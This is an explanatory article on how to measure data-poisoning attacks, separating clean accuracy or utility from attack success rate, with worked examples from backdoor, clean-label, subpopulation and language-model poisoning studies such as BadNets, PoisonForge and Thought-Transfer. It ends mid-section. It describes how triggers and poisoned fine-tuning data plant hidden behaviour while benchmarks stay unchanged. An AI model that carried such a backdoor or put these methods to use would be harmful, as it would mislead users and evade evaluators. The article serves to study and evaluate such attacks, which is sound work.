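# Measuring data poisoning: keeping ordinary task performance apart from the attacker's targeted outcome

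## What does an evaluation of data poisoning measure?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the material a machine-learning model learns from, so that the finished model behaves as an attacker wants. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers' aims that range from lowering a model's overall performance to planting a specific weakness for later use. In the narrow sense, the term covers only training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a separate term, model poisoning, for attacks that change the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Evasion attacks instead alter the inputs to a finished model.

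An evaluation of data poisoning needs at least two measurements: how well the model does its ordinary task, and how often the attacker gets the intended result, which is called the targeted outcome. Many poisoned models still do their ordinary task well, and an evaluator who measures only that will miss the attack. The evaluator still needs the task measurement to distinguish an attack that leaves ordinary performance intact from one that ruins it.

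### One classifier, poisoned in two ways

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. To build one that reads handwritten digits, a developer collects a training set of images and labels each one with the digit it shows. The developer then runs a training procedure that adjusts the model until its answers mostly match the labels. Other labelled images, the test set, are kept out of training because a model can memorise its training images without learning to read new ones. The model's accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly.

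*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) does this with 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One of the models is logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the pixel values for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. After training on clean data, it classified 90.05% of the test images correctly.

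They then poisoned 5% of the training set in two separate experiments. In one, they gave randomly chosen images random wrong labels. Accuracy fell to 87.65%, and to 83.00% when they raised the poisoning rate to 20%. In the other, they added a white square, three pixels by three, to the bottom right corner of images that did not show a zero, and labelled those images as zeros. Accuracy on the untouched test set was 90.10%, with one more image classified correctly than before. But when they added the same square to test images of the other nine digits, the model classified 98.56% of them as zeros.

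An accuracy check would have given some warning of the random labels if someone had the accuracy of a model trained on clean data for comparison, but the model with the square would have passed.

### What each attacker wants

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi et al., 2020) distinguishes the main kinds of poisoning attack by the inputs on which the attacker wants the model to fail and those on which the attacker wants it to keep working.

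In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants to control the model's output on any input that contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, while the model behaves normally on all other inputs. The white square was one such trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives a more worrying example, in which the trigger for a US traffic-sign detector was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned detector misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without poisoning. The attacker needs access to the input as well as the training data, since somebody must put the sticker on the sign. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require both.

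Attackers can use a triggerless targeted attack to cause wrong answers on chosen inputs that they cannot, or prefer not to, modify. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, but can send its own messages to people whose mail ends up in the filter's training set. In an experiment with photographs of dogs and fish, the researchers added one doctored but correctly labelled image to 1,800 training images to make the model misclassify one particular test image. The attack worked in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and overall accuracy dropped by an average of 0.2% from 99.5%. It succeeded every time partly because the researchers retrained only the last layer of an existing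 network, and that layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images, so it could fit every training image, including the doctored one.

A subpopulation attack also leaves the inputs unchanged, but the attacker wants errors across a whole group of inputs, including ones the attacker has never seen. Jagielski and colleagues added 126 poisoned images to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and produced a 74% error rate on one cluster of similar images. Outside the cluster, accuracy stayed close to that of a clean model.

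An availability attack, also called indiscriminate poisoning, aims to make the model perform badly in general. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes email filter useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) explains that the attack filled messages that would be labelled as spam with words common in legitimate mail. The filter then gave legitimate mail a high spam score, and people switch off a filter that discards legitimate mail. The random wrong labels in the digit experiment were a cruder attack of the same kind.

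Three of these attacks differ in how many inputs they affect. A triggerless targeted attack affects a single input, a subpopulation attack affects a group of inputs, and an availability attack affects every input. Backdoors differ from all three because their effect appears only on inputs that somebody has altered.

### The four-cell table

To isolate the poison's effect, an evaluator compares the poisoned model with a control model trained by the same procedure without the poison. The evaluator tests both models on ordinary inputs from the usual test set and on attack inputs, for which the attacker wants the targeted outcome. For a backdoor, the attack inputs are test inputs with the trigger added, while for a triggerless targeted attack they are the attacker's chosen inputs, unmodified.

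That gives four cells. The figures below are invented, for a backdoor in an image classifier.

| | Ordinary inputs: share correct | Attack inputs: share with the targeted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Control model | 94.0% | 1.0% |
| Poisoned model | 93.8% | 97.0% |

Ordinary task performance is what the left column records:

ordinary task performance = ordinary test inputs answered correctly ÷ all ordinary test inputs

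For classifiers, ordinary task performance is usually called clean accuracy. Most requests to a language model have no single right label, so researchers instead score the model on a set of tasks and call that score utility.

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the cell at the bottom right:

ASR = attack test cases in which the targeted outcome occurs ÷ all attack test cases

The attack cases have to exclude inputs for which the targeted outcome is already the right answer. If a model reads a zero with a white square in the corner as a zero, that isn't a success for the attacker, so Khan and Abusaqer stamped their square only on other digits. A case can also be a complete training run rather than a single input. Each case in the dog-and-fish experiment was a training run with its own target, so the 100% success rate means the attack worked on all 1,099 models. The white square's 98.56% is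 a share of the images shown to one model.

The left column counts correct answers and the right column counts one specific wrong answer, so the figures in a row need not add up to a fixed total. An attack input can easily produce an answer that is neither correct nor what the attacker wanted.

The left column shows how much accuracy the attack takes away outside the attacker's target. Here the loss is 0.2 percentage points, or 20 extra mistakes in 10,000 test images. This loss is usually called collateral damage. Measuring it requires the control model's accuracy as well as the poisoned model's 93.8%. If the control model had scored 99%, the same 93.8% would indicate serious harm.

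In the right column, the poison raises the attack success rate (ASR) from 1% to 97%. The rate is 1% without poison because clean models also make mistakes, and some of those happen to be the ones an attacker would want. The number of such mistakes depends heavily on the classes. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on entirely clean labels and then showed it images with a trigger. It classified 0.1% of the trucks as deer and 6.1% of the dogs as cats. An ASR of 6% would therefore be no evidence of an attack on dogs, but on trucks it would be sixty times the accidental rate. Correcting the ASR for these accidental mistakes requires the clean model's cell in this column.

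The control model's row shows whether attack inputs are hard to classify even without poisoning. A sticker covers part of a sign, for example, which may cause errors even in a model that was not poisoned. Gu and colleagues filled all four cells for one version of their traffic-sign attack, in which a yellow square was meant to cause any wrong answer. They reported accuracy in every cell, so a low number for the poisoned network on signs with the square means the attack worked. The control network scored 90.0% on clean signs and 82.0% on signs with the square, while the poisoned network scored 86.4% and 1.3%. The square alone lowered the control network's accuracy by 8 points, and poisoning accounts for the difference between 82.0% and 1.3%.

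For the attack that turned stop signs into speed limits, the same paper gives no result for the control model on stickered signs, so readers can't tell how often an unpoisoned detector would have made the same mistake. The experiment that counted any wrong answer puts a rough upper limit on that rate. There, the control model got 81.3% of stickered stop signs right, which leaves under 19% for errors of every kind. With an ASR of 90.3%, the attack clearly worked, but if the ASR had been 25%, readers couldn't have interpreted it without the missing result. The results tables of Khan and Abusaqer have the same gap. They give clean accuracy for both models, but the rate of false zeros on stamped images only for the poisoned ones.

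In the poisoned model's row, 93.8% and 97.0% show that the same model performs well on the ordinary task and that the attack works. Most papers report this pair. The diagonal comparison, 94.0% against 97.0%, is not useful because the model, the inputs and the event being counted all change at once.

Some attacks fill the table differently. In an availability attack, the attack inputs are the ordinary inputs, so the table has only its left column. One example is the fall from 90.05% to 87.65% under random labels. For a subpopulation attack, the right column holds the error rate inside the chosen group, and Jagielski and colleagues subtract the control model's errors inside and outside that group.

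### Write access and attack budget

Any such table holds only for an attacker with certain powers. Write access is what the attacker can change and in what ways, such as adding images or altering labels without touching the images. The attack budget limits how much the attacker can change within that access. Studies state it as a poison count (the number of poisoned items), a poison rate (their share of the training set), or both.

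Three backdoor studies show how much results depend on these conditions. Dey and Islam reproduced FLIP, an attack that changes only labels. With a budget of 1,500 of the 50,000 labels (3%), the poisoned model classified 99.7% of triggered trucks as "deer". Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an attacker who could add new images with labels they chose, but knew nothing about the face-recognition model or the rest of its training data. Adding about 50 images to some 600,000 clean ones was enough for an ASR above 90%. The attacker in *BadNets* ran the whole training process for the victim and could alter any part of it, provided the returned model had the agreed architecture and was accurate enough.

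All three report success rates above 90%, but the first attacker might be a hired annotator, the second an insider on a data-collection team, and the third a cloud contractor. A ranking by ASR would place them side by side, so an organisation would learn very little from it about which attacker to worry about.

### From one measure to two

Early research on poisoning mostly used a single number, overall error, which measured both the model's performance and the attacker's success. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a type of classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. They trained it on 100 images of two digits, such as 7 and 1, then added one mislabelled image and adjusted it step by step to do as much damage as possible. In the runs they show, that one image raised the error rate from between 2% and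 5% to between 15% and 20%. They also plotted error against the percentage of the training set that was poisoned. Some attacks already had narrower aims. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues had demonstrated attacks that kept a victim from receiving particular emails. The backdoor papers of 2017 made a second number hard to avoid. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who tests the delivered model on held-out data and rejects it if its accuracy is too low, so the attacker must pass that test and also change the answers on triggered inputs. Later that year, Chen and colleagues listed both "attack success rate" and "standard test accuracy" as metrics, and judged the accuracy against a model trained on clean data. In January 2026, *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) described using both as the typical way to evaluate a backdoor. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from November, applies both to models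 that read labelled table rows as context when they make a prediction. It counts correct answers on unmodified rows with the poisoned context in place, and for backdoors it also counts the triggered malicious rows that the model classifies as benign.

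## Why can a poisoned model still do its ordinary task well, and how should that be checked?

A test score is an average over many inputs, and most attackers care about only a few of them. If poisoning changes the model's accuracy on some of the test inputs and leaves the rest alone, then

change in overall accuracy = share of inputs affected × change in accuracy on those inputs

If poisoning makes a model misclassify one targeted image that it would otherwise classify correctly, accuracy on a test set of 10,000 images falls by only 0.01 percentage points. Overall accuracy can also change little when the model fails on a whole group of inputs. If the group makes up 1% of the test set and accuracy on it falls from 95% to 25%, overall accuracy falls by 0.7 points.

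A backdoor shouldn't affect ordinary test images, because none of them contain the trigger. Any loss of accuracy on them is a side effect of training one model to do two jobs. Gu and colleagues measured that side effect on handwritten digits in 2017. Their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and they checked that this pixel was dark in every clean image. They tried the attack 90 times, once for each way of turning one digit into another. The poisoned networks' error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above the 0.5% of an unpoisoned network, and in some cases it was 0.05 points lower. On digits with the bright pixel, the networks gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time.

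Learning the ordinary task hardly conflicts with learning the attacker's rule. No clean digit has a bright corner, so a network can learn a rule about that corner without changing how it classifies other images. Gu and colleagues found some evidence of this separation inside the networks. In the digit networks, a few of the first-layer filters (small pattern detectors) specifically detected the trigger. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters, but groups of neurons in a late layer became active only when the sticker was present. The separation wasn't perfect, since errors on clean digits rose as the researchers added more triggered images to the training set.

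### Losses that an average hides

The traffic-sign results show that such a loss can be concentrated in one class. Gu and colleagues repeated their stop-sign attack with two other stickers in place of the yellow square. With a bomb sticker, average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, which they called comparable. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, while accuracy on stop signs and warning signs stayed within about a point of the control model's. With a flower sticker, average accuracy rose slightly, to 90.2%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs still fell by 3.6 points.

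The yellow-square detector also did worse on speed-limit signs, so all three detectors lost accuracy on the class the attacker had chosen as the wrong answer. That could partly be luck, because all three are compared with the same control model, which may have happened to do well on speed-limit signs. Still, an evaluator who has per-class accuracy should check it, starting with the attacker's class.

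The same problem is harder in a language model, which has no short list of classes to check. Researchers usually rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether medical benchmarks would reveal a model trained on false medical information. They used The Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and used GPT-3.5 to write false articles about them. In the first experiments they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields. The resulting models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects.

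The researchers then used less poisoned data, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words) with vaccine misinformation, according to a passage from the study quoted in Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well*. That is 0.001% of the training data, or 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. Harmful content increased by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes the measure as harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts. On five medical benchmarks, the poisoned models did about as well as the control models.

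TechSpot also reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the 0.001% dose. That figure is harder to use than the 4.8% because TechSpot gives no control model's rate to compare it with.

Benchmarks fail to detect the poisoning partly because few of their questions cover the targeted topics. If 1% of a benchmark's questions concerned vaccines, and the model did 4.8 points worse on those, its score would fall by 0.05 points, or half a question in a thousand. This can't be the whole explanation, since the more heavily poisoned models also produced harmful content outside the targeted topics. A model may well choose the right answer to a set benchmark question and still write something harmful when a person asks for advice in their own words. To find that kind of damage, an evaluator has to read or score the model's free text.

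### Three measurements in PoisonForge

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) separated the attacker's target from the ordinary tasks at the outset. They studied fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing language model further on examples of instructions and good responses. Their attacker wants the model to insert certain content into its output on only one task. The main target task was writing a poem from a title, and the content might be the year 1997 or the name of any country in Central America.

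Each training run used 50 examples from each of 20 ordinary tasks and 10 poisoned examples of the target task, for a total of 1,010. The experiment covered 12 models and 16 versions of the attack. The versions varied in the kind of content (years, animals, places or people's names), whether it was a fixed word or any word from a category, and whether each poisoned example mentioned it once or five times.

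They then took three measurements:

- The ASR is the share of responses to 500 target-task prompts that contain the attacker's content.
- The spillover rate is the share of responses that contain the same content on 500 other prompts, ten from each of 50 ordinary tasks that were absent from training.
- The benchmark change is the difference in score between the poisoned model and the original model on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, three general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

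The results for four of the 12 models show how much these can vary.

| Model | Mean ASR | Highest ASR | Mean spillover | Mean size of benchmark change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 46.5% | 91.5% | 0.16% | 0.8 points |
| Qwen-2-14B | 52.2% | 90.5% | 0.35% | 1.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8% | 86.3% | 1.38% | 0.8 points |
| Mistral-7B | 25.9% | 57.1% | 1.33% | 2.0 points |

The first row combines results from different models. The 91.5% attack success rate comes from a copy of Qwen-3-8B that learned to mention years from a list. The 0.16% spillover rate is an average over all 16 versions of the attack, and the 0.8-point drop on benchmarks comes from another copy, which learned to mention 1997.

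The 0.8 points is the average size of Qwen-3-8B's changes, which Sun and colleagues calculated without regard to direction. The model lost 0.3 points on MMLU and 0.3 on ARC-Challenge but gained 1.9 on HellaSwag, so on average it improved by 0.4 points. Averaging the sizes is a sensible way to measure how much a model has changed, but checking for collateral damage requires the signs. Sun and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores drop by at most one point, but their results include a drop of 2.4 points for Gemma-2-9B on HellaSwag.

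Benchmark scores alone would not have shown which models wrote the attacker's poems. Most of the runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. When Sun and colleagues instead trained all the weights of three models on poisoned data, the mean ASR was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA. Yet the benchmark scores under the two methods never differed by more than 2.6 points.

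### Spillover and loss of utility

Spillover and loss of utility are easily confused because both concern inputs that the attacker did not target. In a classifier, they overlap. If a backdoored model classifies an ordinary photograph of a dog as "cat", the attacker's class, that is spillover, and the mistake also lowers clean accuracy.

A language model can lose accuracy on ordinary tasks without spillover, which is when the attacker's content appears in ordinary answers, and spillover can occur without any loss of accuracy. For example, a model might translate a sentence correctly but add the attacker's remark about 1997, and a grader who checks only the translation would still mark it right. Another model might get worse at arithmetic and never mention 1997. PoisonForge's three benchmarks can't measure spillover, however many questions they contain, because they are all multiple choice.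 The model only has to pick one of the answers on offer, so the attacker's content has nowhere to appear.

Like accuracy, spillover rates are averages and can hide a concentrated effect. Sun and colleagues report a mean of 0.47% over all models and versions, with a maximum of 6.6% for any one version. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) examined 108 poisoned models task by task, with 90 responses on each of 140 tasks other than the target. The results depended heavily on the target task. When the target was writing dialogue, the median rate on other tasks was 0.3%, and only one of 36 models exceeded 60% on any of them. When the target was writing verse, 16 of 36 models exceeded 60% on at least one other task. One of these 36 models, trained to mention years, exceeded 10% on 106 of the 140 tasks.

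Mean spillover can hide a high rate on a single task. A model that produces the attacker's content 60% of the time on one other task, and never on the remaining 139, has a mean spillover of 0.43%. Of the 36 models whose target was a long narrative, 23 produced the attacker's content more often on some other task than on the target task. In six of those cases the other task was also writing long texts, which suggests that the models had learned a broader category than the attacker intended. So it makes sense to report the highest rate on any other task alongside the mean, and to test tasks closely related to the target.

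A measured spillover of zero is stronger evidence when more requests were tested. If a poisoned model shows the attacker's behavior on 3% of the requests the attacker didn't target, a test of 100 such requests will still find no spillover about one time in twenty.

### Which control model is the fair one?

Sun and colleagues compared each poisoned model with the original model, which had not been fine-tuned. The difference therefore includes the effects of both the 1,000 clean examples and the 10 poisoned ones. *Thought-Transfer* shows how misleading this comparison can be.

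Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning. In 10 organic chemistry problems, they altered the reasoning so that it promoted a made-up textbook, and left the questions and the correct final answers as they were. The finished model recommended the book in 79.0% of its answers about chemistry reading, and in none of its answers on other topics. In another version, altered chemistry problems made the model recommend a particular VPN in 69.0% of answers about online privacy. That poisoned model was also much better at reasoning than the original:

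| Benchmark | Original model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.0% | 88.2% |
| GPQA | 39.4% | 51.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 33.3% |

The reasoning data produced the 10–15% improvement in benchmark performance that the paper's abstract reports alongside the attack's success rates. The original model had not been trained on worked reasoning, and 990 of the 1,000 training problems were clean. Isolating the poison's effect requires a comparison with a model trained on the same 1,000 problems with the original reasoning in all of them. Chaudhari and colleagues included such a model when they varied the poison rate from 0% to 2%, and benchmark scores stayed about the same throughout. They describe the poison's effect on these scores as marginal.

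Model size also affects the comparison. After training, smaller versions with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters scored lower on benchmarks than the original models. Ordinary training probably caused both this drop and the larger models' gains, but an evaluator who used the original models as the control would conclude that the same poisoned data damages small models and improves large ones.

A developer deciding whether to use a dataset from the internet can compare the original model with one trained on that dataset, but can't make a clean version of the dataset without knowing what the attacker changed. If the new model scores ten points higher, the developer will probably keep it, which benefits the attacker whether or not the poison contributed to the gain. The gain over the original model is therefore the relevant number for studying how poisoned data spreads, but measuring collateral damage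 requires a control model trained on clean data.

The choice of comparison model can also change how strong an attack appears. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an original model, a model fine-tuned on clean answers and a model fine-tuned on poisoned answers. They asked each whether hospital patients should receive a COVID-19 vaccine, which the poisoned answers discouraged. The original Llama-2 70B recommended it for 8.0% of patients, the clean fine-tuned version for 86.6% and the poisoned version for 2.5%. The poisoned model's rate was therefore 5.5 percentage points below the original model's, but 84.1 points below the clean fine-tuned model's. The clean model's high rate presumably came from GPT-4, which the researchers used to write the clean answers and which had recommended the vaccine to every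 test patient.

A control trained on "the same data without the poison" can either have clean examples in place of the poisoned ones or lack those examples altogether. Chaudhari and colleagues altered existing examples, so restoring them gives a control with the same number of examples on the same subjects. In PoisonForge, the attacker adds 10 poems to a training set that has none. Removing them gives a control trained on no poems, so any difference between the two models could come from training on poems rather than from the poison. Replacing them with 10 ordinary poems would remove that doubt. It would also show whether clean fine-tuning alone causes any of the spillover, where the attacker's content appears on ordinary tasks. Sun and colleagues attribute all of the spillover to poisoning because the original models never mentioned that content on ordinary tasks, but that comparison doesn't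 show what clean fine-tuning alone would have done.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares its poisoned models with models fine-tuned without poison. Most differences in BLEU, a score for how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer, are below one point, but three are drops of 2.3 to 2.9 points from scores in the thirties. For the largest drop, another measure, the predictability of the reference answers to the model, was unchanged. The paper concludes that poisoning "largely preserves utility". That is a fair summary, but a comparison with the models before fine-tuning could easily have hidden those three drops, because the gains from fine-tuning would have offset them.

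### How much of the difference is noise?

A drop of two or three points can be real damage, or it can come from which questions happened to be in the test. For two models with accuracy *p*, tested on separate sets of *n* items each, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

and 1.96 times that gives the usual 95% margin. At 90% accuracy and 500 items the margin is 3.7 points. With 10,000 items it is 0.8 points.

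Suppose a control model scores 90% on 500 items and a poisoned model scores 89% on another 500. The difference is not statistically significant, so a paper might report that poisoning caused no significant drop. But the true drop could be as large as 4.7 points. The test was too small to detect a loss that most users would care about, so its result doesn't show that there was no loss.

The better procedure is to decide first how large a loss would matter, and then check whether the result, with its margin of error, rules out a loss that large. If the two models are given different questions, measuring the difference to within one point at 90% accuracy takes nearly 7,000 questions for each model. Giving both models the same questions greatly reduces the number needed, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't help determine which model is better. Suppose that, out of 500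 questions, the poisoned model fails 10 that the control model answers correctly and gets 5 right that the control model fails. The drop is still one point, but the margin of error is about 1.5 points instead of 3.7. Studies usually give both models the same questions, so they could report these two counts without further testing.

Some published claims of unchanged performance hold up well under this kind of check. The largest increase in error that Gu and colleagues found in 90 attempts was 0.17 points, or 17 of the 10,000 digits in MNIST's standard test set. That is within the margin of error, which is about 0.2 points at such a low error rate, even for separate test sets.

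The results for GPT-4o in Yang and colleagues are less reassuring. They fine-tuned it on clean or poisoned answers for three medical tasks and gave each version three medical benchmarks, which makes nine comparisons. They describe the scores as similar. Six of the nine poisoned models' scores were lower, and by the paper's own standard errors two of the drops are too large for chance:

| Task the model was fine-tuned on | Benchmark | Clean | Poisoned | Drop | 95% margin |
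|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine advice | MedMCQA | 73.6% | 69.9% | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Drug advice | PubMedQA | 67.7% | 61.2% | 6.5 | 4.1 |

Both of these differences are large enough to remain significant after correcting for the nine comparisons, which could have produced a false alarm by chance. The poisoned versions were trained only on poisoned answers, so they could plausibly have lost some general medical knowledge.

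In PoisonForge, whether a score change could be chance depends more on the size of the benchmark than on the size of the change. The largest of the 36 changes is a 3.4-point gain for Qwen-2-14B on ARC-Challenge. That benchmark has about 1,200 questions, which gives a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so the gain may be chance. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, and the 2.4-point drop there for Gemma-2-9B is twice the margin of error. Sun and colleagues attribute the mix of gains and losses to random fluctuation, but chance in the selection of questions is unlikely to explain that drop. It could still come from the LoRA fine-tuning rather than the poison, since training all of Gemma's weights on poisoned data left its HellaSwag score 0.2 points above the original. Separating the two explanations would require a LoRA model fine-tuned on clean data.

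The same check applies to improvements. The AIME 2024 exams had 30 problems in total, so the rise from 20.0% to 33.3% in *Thought-Transfer* means the model solved 10 instead of 6. That would be weak evidence on its own, but the ten-point gain on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, is well outside the margin of error.

All these margins cover only the choice of test questions. Training is also random, so two clean models trained from different random starting points will not score exactly the same. Chaudhari and colleagues repeated their textbook attack three times, and the ASR had a standard deviation of about two points. A single poisoned model and a single control model can therefore differ by chance in training. Testing them on more questions cannot rule this out, so it is necessary to train several of each.

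### Why one combined score misleads

An attacker wants both ordinary accuracy and ASR to be high, but averaging them into a single score can hide how useful the attack is. A poisoned model with 95% accuracy and 40% ASR averages 67.5%, and so does one with 70% accuracy and 65% ASR. The second model gets three in ten ordinary requests wrong, so its users may well replace it before the attacker gets any use out of it.

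Weighting the two numbers differently doesn't solve this, because a large enough ASR can still make up for any loss of accuracy. The last experiment in *BadNets* is an example. Gu and colleagues imagined a user who downloads a poisoned detector of US traffic signs and retrains part of it on clean pictures of Swedish ones. The backdoor survived in a weaker form, and Gu and colleagues then strengthened it by multiplying the weights leading into the neurons that respond to the trigger. The attacker's goal was any wrong answer on signs with the trigger, so the error rate on those signs is the ASR.

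| Multiplier | Accuracy on clean signs | Errors on signs with the trigger | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 38.4% | 56.7% |
| 10 | 71.3% | 50.3% | 60.8% |
| 20 | 68.3% | 54.9% | 61.6% |
| 100 | 59.4% | 69.2% | 64.3% |

The strongest version is the best attack by the average, but on clean signs it scores 13 points below the Swedish detector built from an honest US model, which scored 72.7%. If a customer rejects any model that scores below 70% on clean signs, the attacker's best choice in this table is a multiplier of 10, and the two stronger versions are useless. If the minimum is 65%, the best choice is a multiplier of 20. Customers will set different minimums, and readers can apply their own only if the study reports both columns.

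## How should the attacker's targeted outcome be counted?

Clean accuracy means much the same in every classifier study, but the attack success rate (ASR) depends on what the attacker wants. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines ASR as the average of a success function that the attacker supplies. The function returns 1 when the attack succeeds on a test case, 0 when it fails, and a value in between when the result is uncertain. For classifiers, only the attacker's chosen label counts as success in a targeted attack, while any wrong label counts in an untargeted one, so the same outputs give an untargeted ASR at least as high as the targeted ASR.

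An evaluator also has to choose the test inputs, the number of attempts at each input, and the stage of training at which to test. A reader can't interpret the result without knowing these choices.

### What counts as a success

For text, the simplest test is to search the output for the attacker's words. In the poem experiments described above, Sun and colleagues searched for the target as a whole word, or for any term from a fixed list when the target was a category. *Localize-and-Detect* accepts only category members that appeared in the model's own poisoned training examples. Suppose the attacker wants the model to mention any Central American country, and the poisoned poems mention only Guatemala and Costa Rica. A poem about Belize would count as a success under the first rule but not under the second.

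Longer outputs also give the word more chances to appear. When *Localize-and-Detect* raised the response limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens for the same models, the median ASR on its long-narrative task rose from 16.7% to 28.9%.

Sometimes a model would have used the target word even without poisoning. One model trained to mention birds in its verses did so in 92% of responses, but the original model also uses the word when it writes verse. Checking the original model on ordinary tasks, as Sun and colleagues did, wouldn't help here because one would expect birds in poems, so the original model's rate has to be measured on the target task itself.

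Safety researchers often count an attack as successful whenever the model doesn't refuse a harmful request. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) computes the attack success rate (ASR) as one minus the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Under that rule, a model so damaged that it answers everything with gibberish has an ASR of 100%.

To count something looser than a fixed phrase, such as harmful advice, researchers need a judge, which is often another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out how a judge's mistakes affect an ASR. Their examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a finished model to comply with harmful requests, but the formula applies to poisoning as well:

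expected ASR = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

Here *α* is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. In one of their examples, two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge labels about 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but the expected ASR is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. In a poisoning study, the two systems could be the control model and the poisoned model, and the judge's errors alone would then produce a 14-point difference in ASR.

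An evaluator who has estimated both error rates from human labels can solve for the true rate:

*α* = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, a measured attack success rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of 5.9%. An attack that never worked would have a measured success rate of 5%.

Those error rates have to be measured on the kind of output under test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on jailbreak responses. On one model's answers to plain harmful requests, one judge was right only 45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The set included only responses that a different judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy cases, so judges probably do better on a model's full output. But an earlier validation on easier text would not have revealed the problem.

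### Which inputs belong in the denominator?

Leaving inputs from the target class in the denominator can inflate an ASR considerably. If a classifier has two equally common classes and makes no mistakes, a trigger with no effect has an ASR of 50%, and an attack that works on half of the eligible inputs has an ASR of 75%. With ten classes, these figures are 10% and 55%, so the error is worst for tasks such as sentiment analysis, which often have only two labels.

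*BITE* (2022), a study of text backdoors, excludes these inputs. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) defines ASR as the fraction of clean test samples that the model assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger, without specifying whether these inputs count.

Some researchers also leave out inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts successes only among inputs that the backdoored model classified correctly before the trigger was added, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle* has a similar rule for classifiers. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) attacks 1,480 table rows separately, each with one right and one wrong label. One of its models, TabICL, got 173 of these rows wrong without an attack, which leaves 1,307.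 If those 173 had counted as successes, TabICL would have had an ASR of 11.7% before any attack.

The disadvantage is that each model gets its own denominator. TabPFN, the second model in that study, predicted 1,316 rows correctly, but these were not exactly the same rows that the first model got right, so the paper compares the two models by dataset instead of row by row. The filter also doesn't exclude errors that the trigger causes even in a clean model, so the evaluator still needs the control model.

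The dog-and-fish experiment and *SAGE* (2026), a study of how to clean poisoned training data, both use a single target image per trial. Each trial then contributes only one result to the ASR, so a large test set doesn't make the ASR more precise. If an attack fails in all 20 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%. The choice of targets matters too. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) points out that an average over random targets mixes easy ones with hard ones.

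### Subtracting what a clean model does

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, showed how large the clean model's share of an ASR can be. They studied text classifiers, and two of their attacks use triggers that are hard to notice. The style attack rewrites a whole sentence in the manner of, for example, poetry, and the syntactic attack rewrites it with a particular sentence structure. For comparison they also tested a text version of BadNets, which inserts conspicuous fixed words. They trained one model on clean data and one on partly poisoned data, then gave both the same triggered inputs. These are the results for BERT, a widely used language model, on the sentiment dataset SST-2:

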